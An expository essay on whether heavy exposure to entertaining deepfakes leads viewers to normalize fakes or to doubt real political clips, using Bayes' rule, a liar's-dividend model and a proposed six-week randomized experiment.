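No published study seems to have tested how people judge political clips after weeks of watching entertaining fakes. The closest is an experiment described in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, in which each of 1,346 participants watched one of four videos of Donald Trump. Three were deepfakes in which he retracted false statements about wind energy in a serious, satirical or gently humorous way. The fourth was a real video in which he discussed government spending. All three fakes reduced belief in the false statements, although nearly 80% of participants recognised the video as fake.

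This shows that a fake can persuade people who know it is fake, though in this case it persuaded them of something true. But a single viewing can't show the effect of watching fakes regularly. Surveys don't settle this either. *The Role of Self-Efficacy and Intellectual Humility* (2025) relates people's reports of seeing deepfakes to cynicism about the media, but cynical people may report more deepfakes because they suspect more of what they see.

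| Proposed mechanism | What it would cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers stop noticing labels | Normalization, mainly for labelled fakes | Weak: one study of sharing, plus research on other warnings |
| Realistic fakes stop seeming suspicious | Normalization if viewers don't know the clips are fake, doubt if they do | Moderate for headlines, untested for video |
| Repetition breeds belief | Belief in the repeated claim | Weak: studies conflict and don't concern new clips |
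| Practice builds skill | Better discernment | Weak: teaching sometimes helps, practice alone hasn't |
| Viewers learn to doubt everything | Less belief in real and fake clips | Moderate for warnings and late reveals, untested for entertainment |

General doubt has the best support of the three predictions, and normalization has the least. But researchers have mostly studied warnings and false news, which are most likely to cause doubt, so the ranking could change once somebody studies entertainment.

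### How far to doubt a realistic clip

Some doubt about a clip is reasonable, and how much depends on what share of clips of that kind are fake. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating an estimate with new evidence, combines that share with how real the clip looks.

The test by Xue and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well people judge by appearance. Their participants took 63% of real clips and 38% of fakes to be real. If *s* is the share of clips that are fake, then for a clip that looks real:

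chance it is fake = 0.38*s* ÷ (0.38*s* + 0.63(1 − *s*))

| Share of such clips that are fake | Chance of a fake if the clip looks real | Chance of a fake if the clip looks fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 6% | 16% |
| 40% | 29% | 53% |

When 1% of clips are fake, viewers should believe nearly all of them, including those that look odd, because many real clips look odd too. At 40%, viewers should seriously doubt even a convincing clip. If fakes became impossible to recognise, viewers could learn nothing from a clip's appearance, and both chances would equal the share in the first column.

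When a feed is full of harmless fakes, its overall share of fakes is a poor guide to the share among political clips. Suppose someone watches 200 realistic clips in a month. Of the 100 entertainment clips, 76 are fake, and of the 100 political clips, four are. Overall, 40% of the clips are fake, but only 4% of the political ones are. A viewer who applies the overall figure to politics will think a convincing political clip has a 29% chance of being fake, when the chance is about 2.5%.

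The same feed can also cause the opposite mistake. Because 76 of the 80 fakes (95%) are harmless, the viewer may conclude that fakes are nothing to worry about, but that share doesn't show how likely a political clip is to be fake. This mistake leads people to treat fakes as normal, whereas the first leads to general doubt. Neither the number of fakes nor their quality determines which mistake people make.

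A sensible viewer would also consider the circumstances when judging how likely a clip is to be fake. An anonymous clip that appears the night before a vote deserves more suspicion than a speech on a broadcaster's website.

Liars benefit if the public overestimates the share of political fakes, even if no one makes any more of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a model of the liar's dividend in which a politician's ability to deny a genuine recording depends on how likely recordings of that kind are to be fake. In the example above, a politician should get only 4% deniability, but would get 40% from viewers who judged by the whole feed.

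The model also covers digital signatures that prove where a recording came from. Nobody could plausibly deny a signed recording. But if 90% of genuine political recordings were signed and fakes weren't, an unsigned recording in this example would have about a 29% chance of being fake, up from 4%. People would then be less likely to believe a witness who filmed a real event on an old phone that can't sign recordings.

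### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could test the normalization claim with about 1,800 people over roughly two months. Each participant would watch ten short clips a day on an app for six weeks. Seven would be the same for everyone, and the other three would depend on which of four groups the participant was randomly assigned to:

- **Labelled fakes:** comic sketches with performers' synthetic doubles and a permanent label.
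- **Unlabelled fakes:** the same sketches without the label.
- **Control:** the same sketches, performed by the real people.
- **Warnings:** the control sketches, plus a weekly message about the dangers of deepfakes.

Using performers who consent makes the comparison fairer, because they can record every script themselves as well as license their doubles, so the jokes and faces would be the same in every group. The fourth group would let researchers separate the effect of watching fakes from the effect of hearing about them. The consent form should say that the researchers will withhold some details until the end, but it should not mention AI, because that would warn participants.

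In the seventh week, the app would mix 20 political clips into the feed, ten real and ten fake. Retired politicians from several parties could agree to take part and record genuine statements on the same subjects as the fakes. Each clip would have a real and a fake version, and the app would randomly choose which one each participant saw. Participants would answer questions about what the politician thinks, and would say which clips they thought were real only after the last one. A few extra fakes with small labels would show whether people had stopped noticing the labels. The researchers would repeat the test with new clips two weeks later, much as Geissler and colleagues did with images, and then tell everyone which clips were fake.

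If people believe 40% of the fakes on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between individuals, about 290 people per group would have to finish the study for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change. Each group should start with about 440 to allow for a third dropping out. The researchers would also have to check who leaves, because people who are tired of synthetic comedy may be the most likely to quit. Even in a single online survey, Ternovski and colleagues lost 4.9% of one group and 1.8% of the others.

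The researchers should publish their criteria before they start. Normalization would be the best explanation if either group that watched fakes later believed a share of the political fakes at least five points higher than the control group's. If this happened only in the unlabelled group, broadcasters could probably prevent it with a permanent caption. If belief in real and fake clips fell by similar amounts, the fakes would have caused general doubt. If only the warned group changed, the warnings would be the cause. If the results ruled out a change of five points in either direction, broadcasters could stop worrying about large effects from a few sketches a day, at least among adults over six weeks. Children who grow up with synthetic presenters would need a separate, much longer study.
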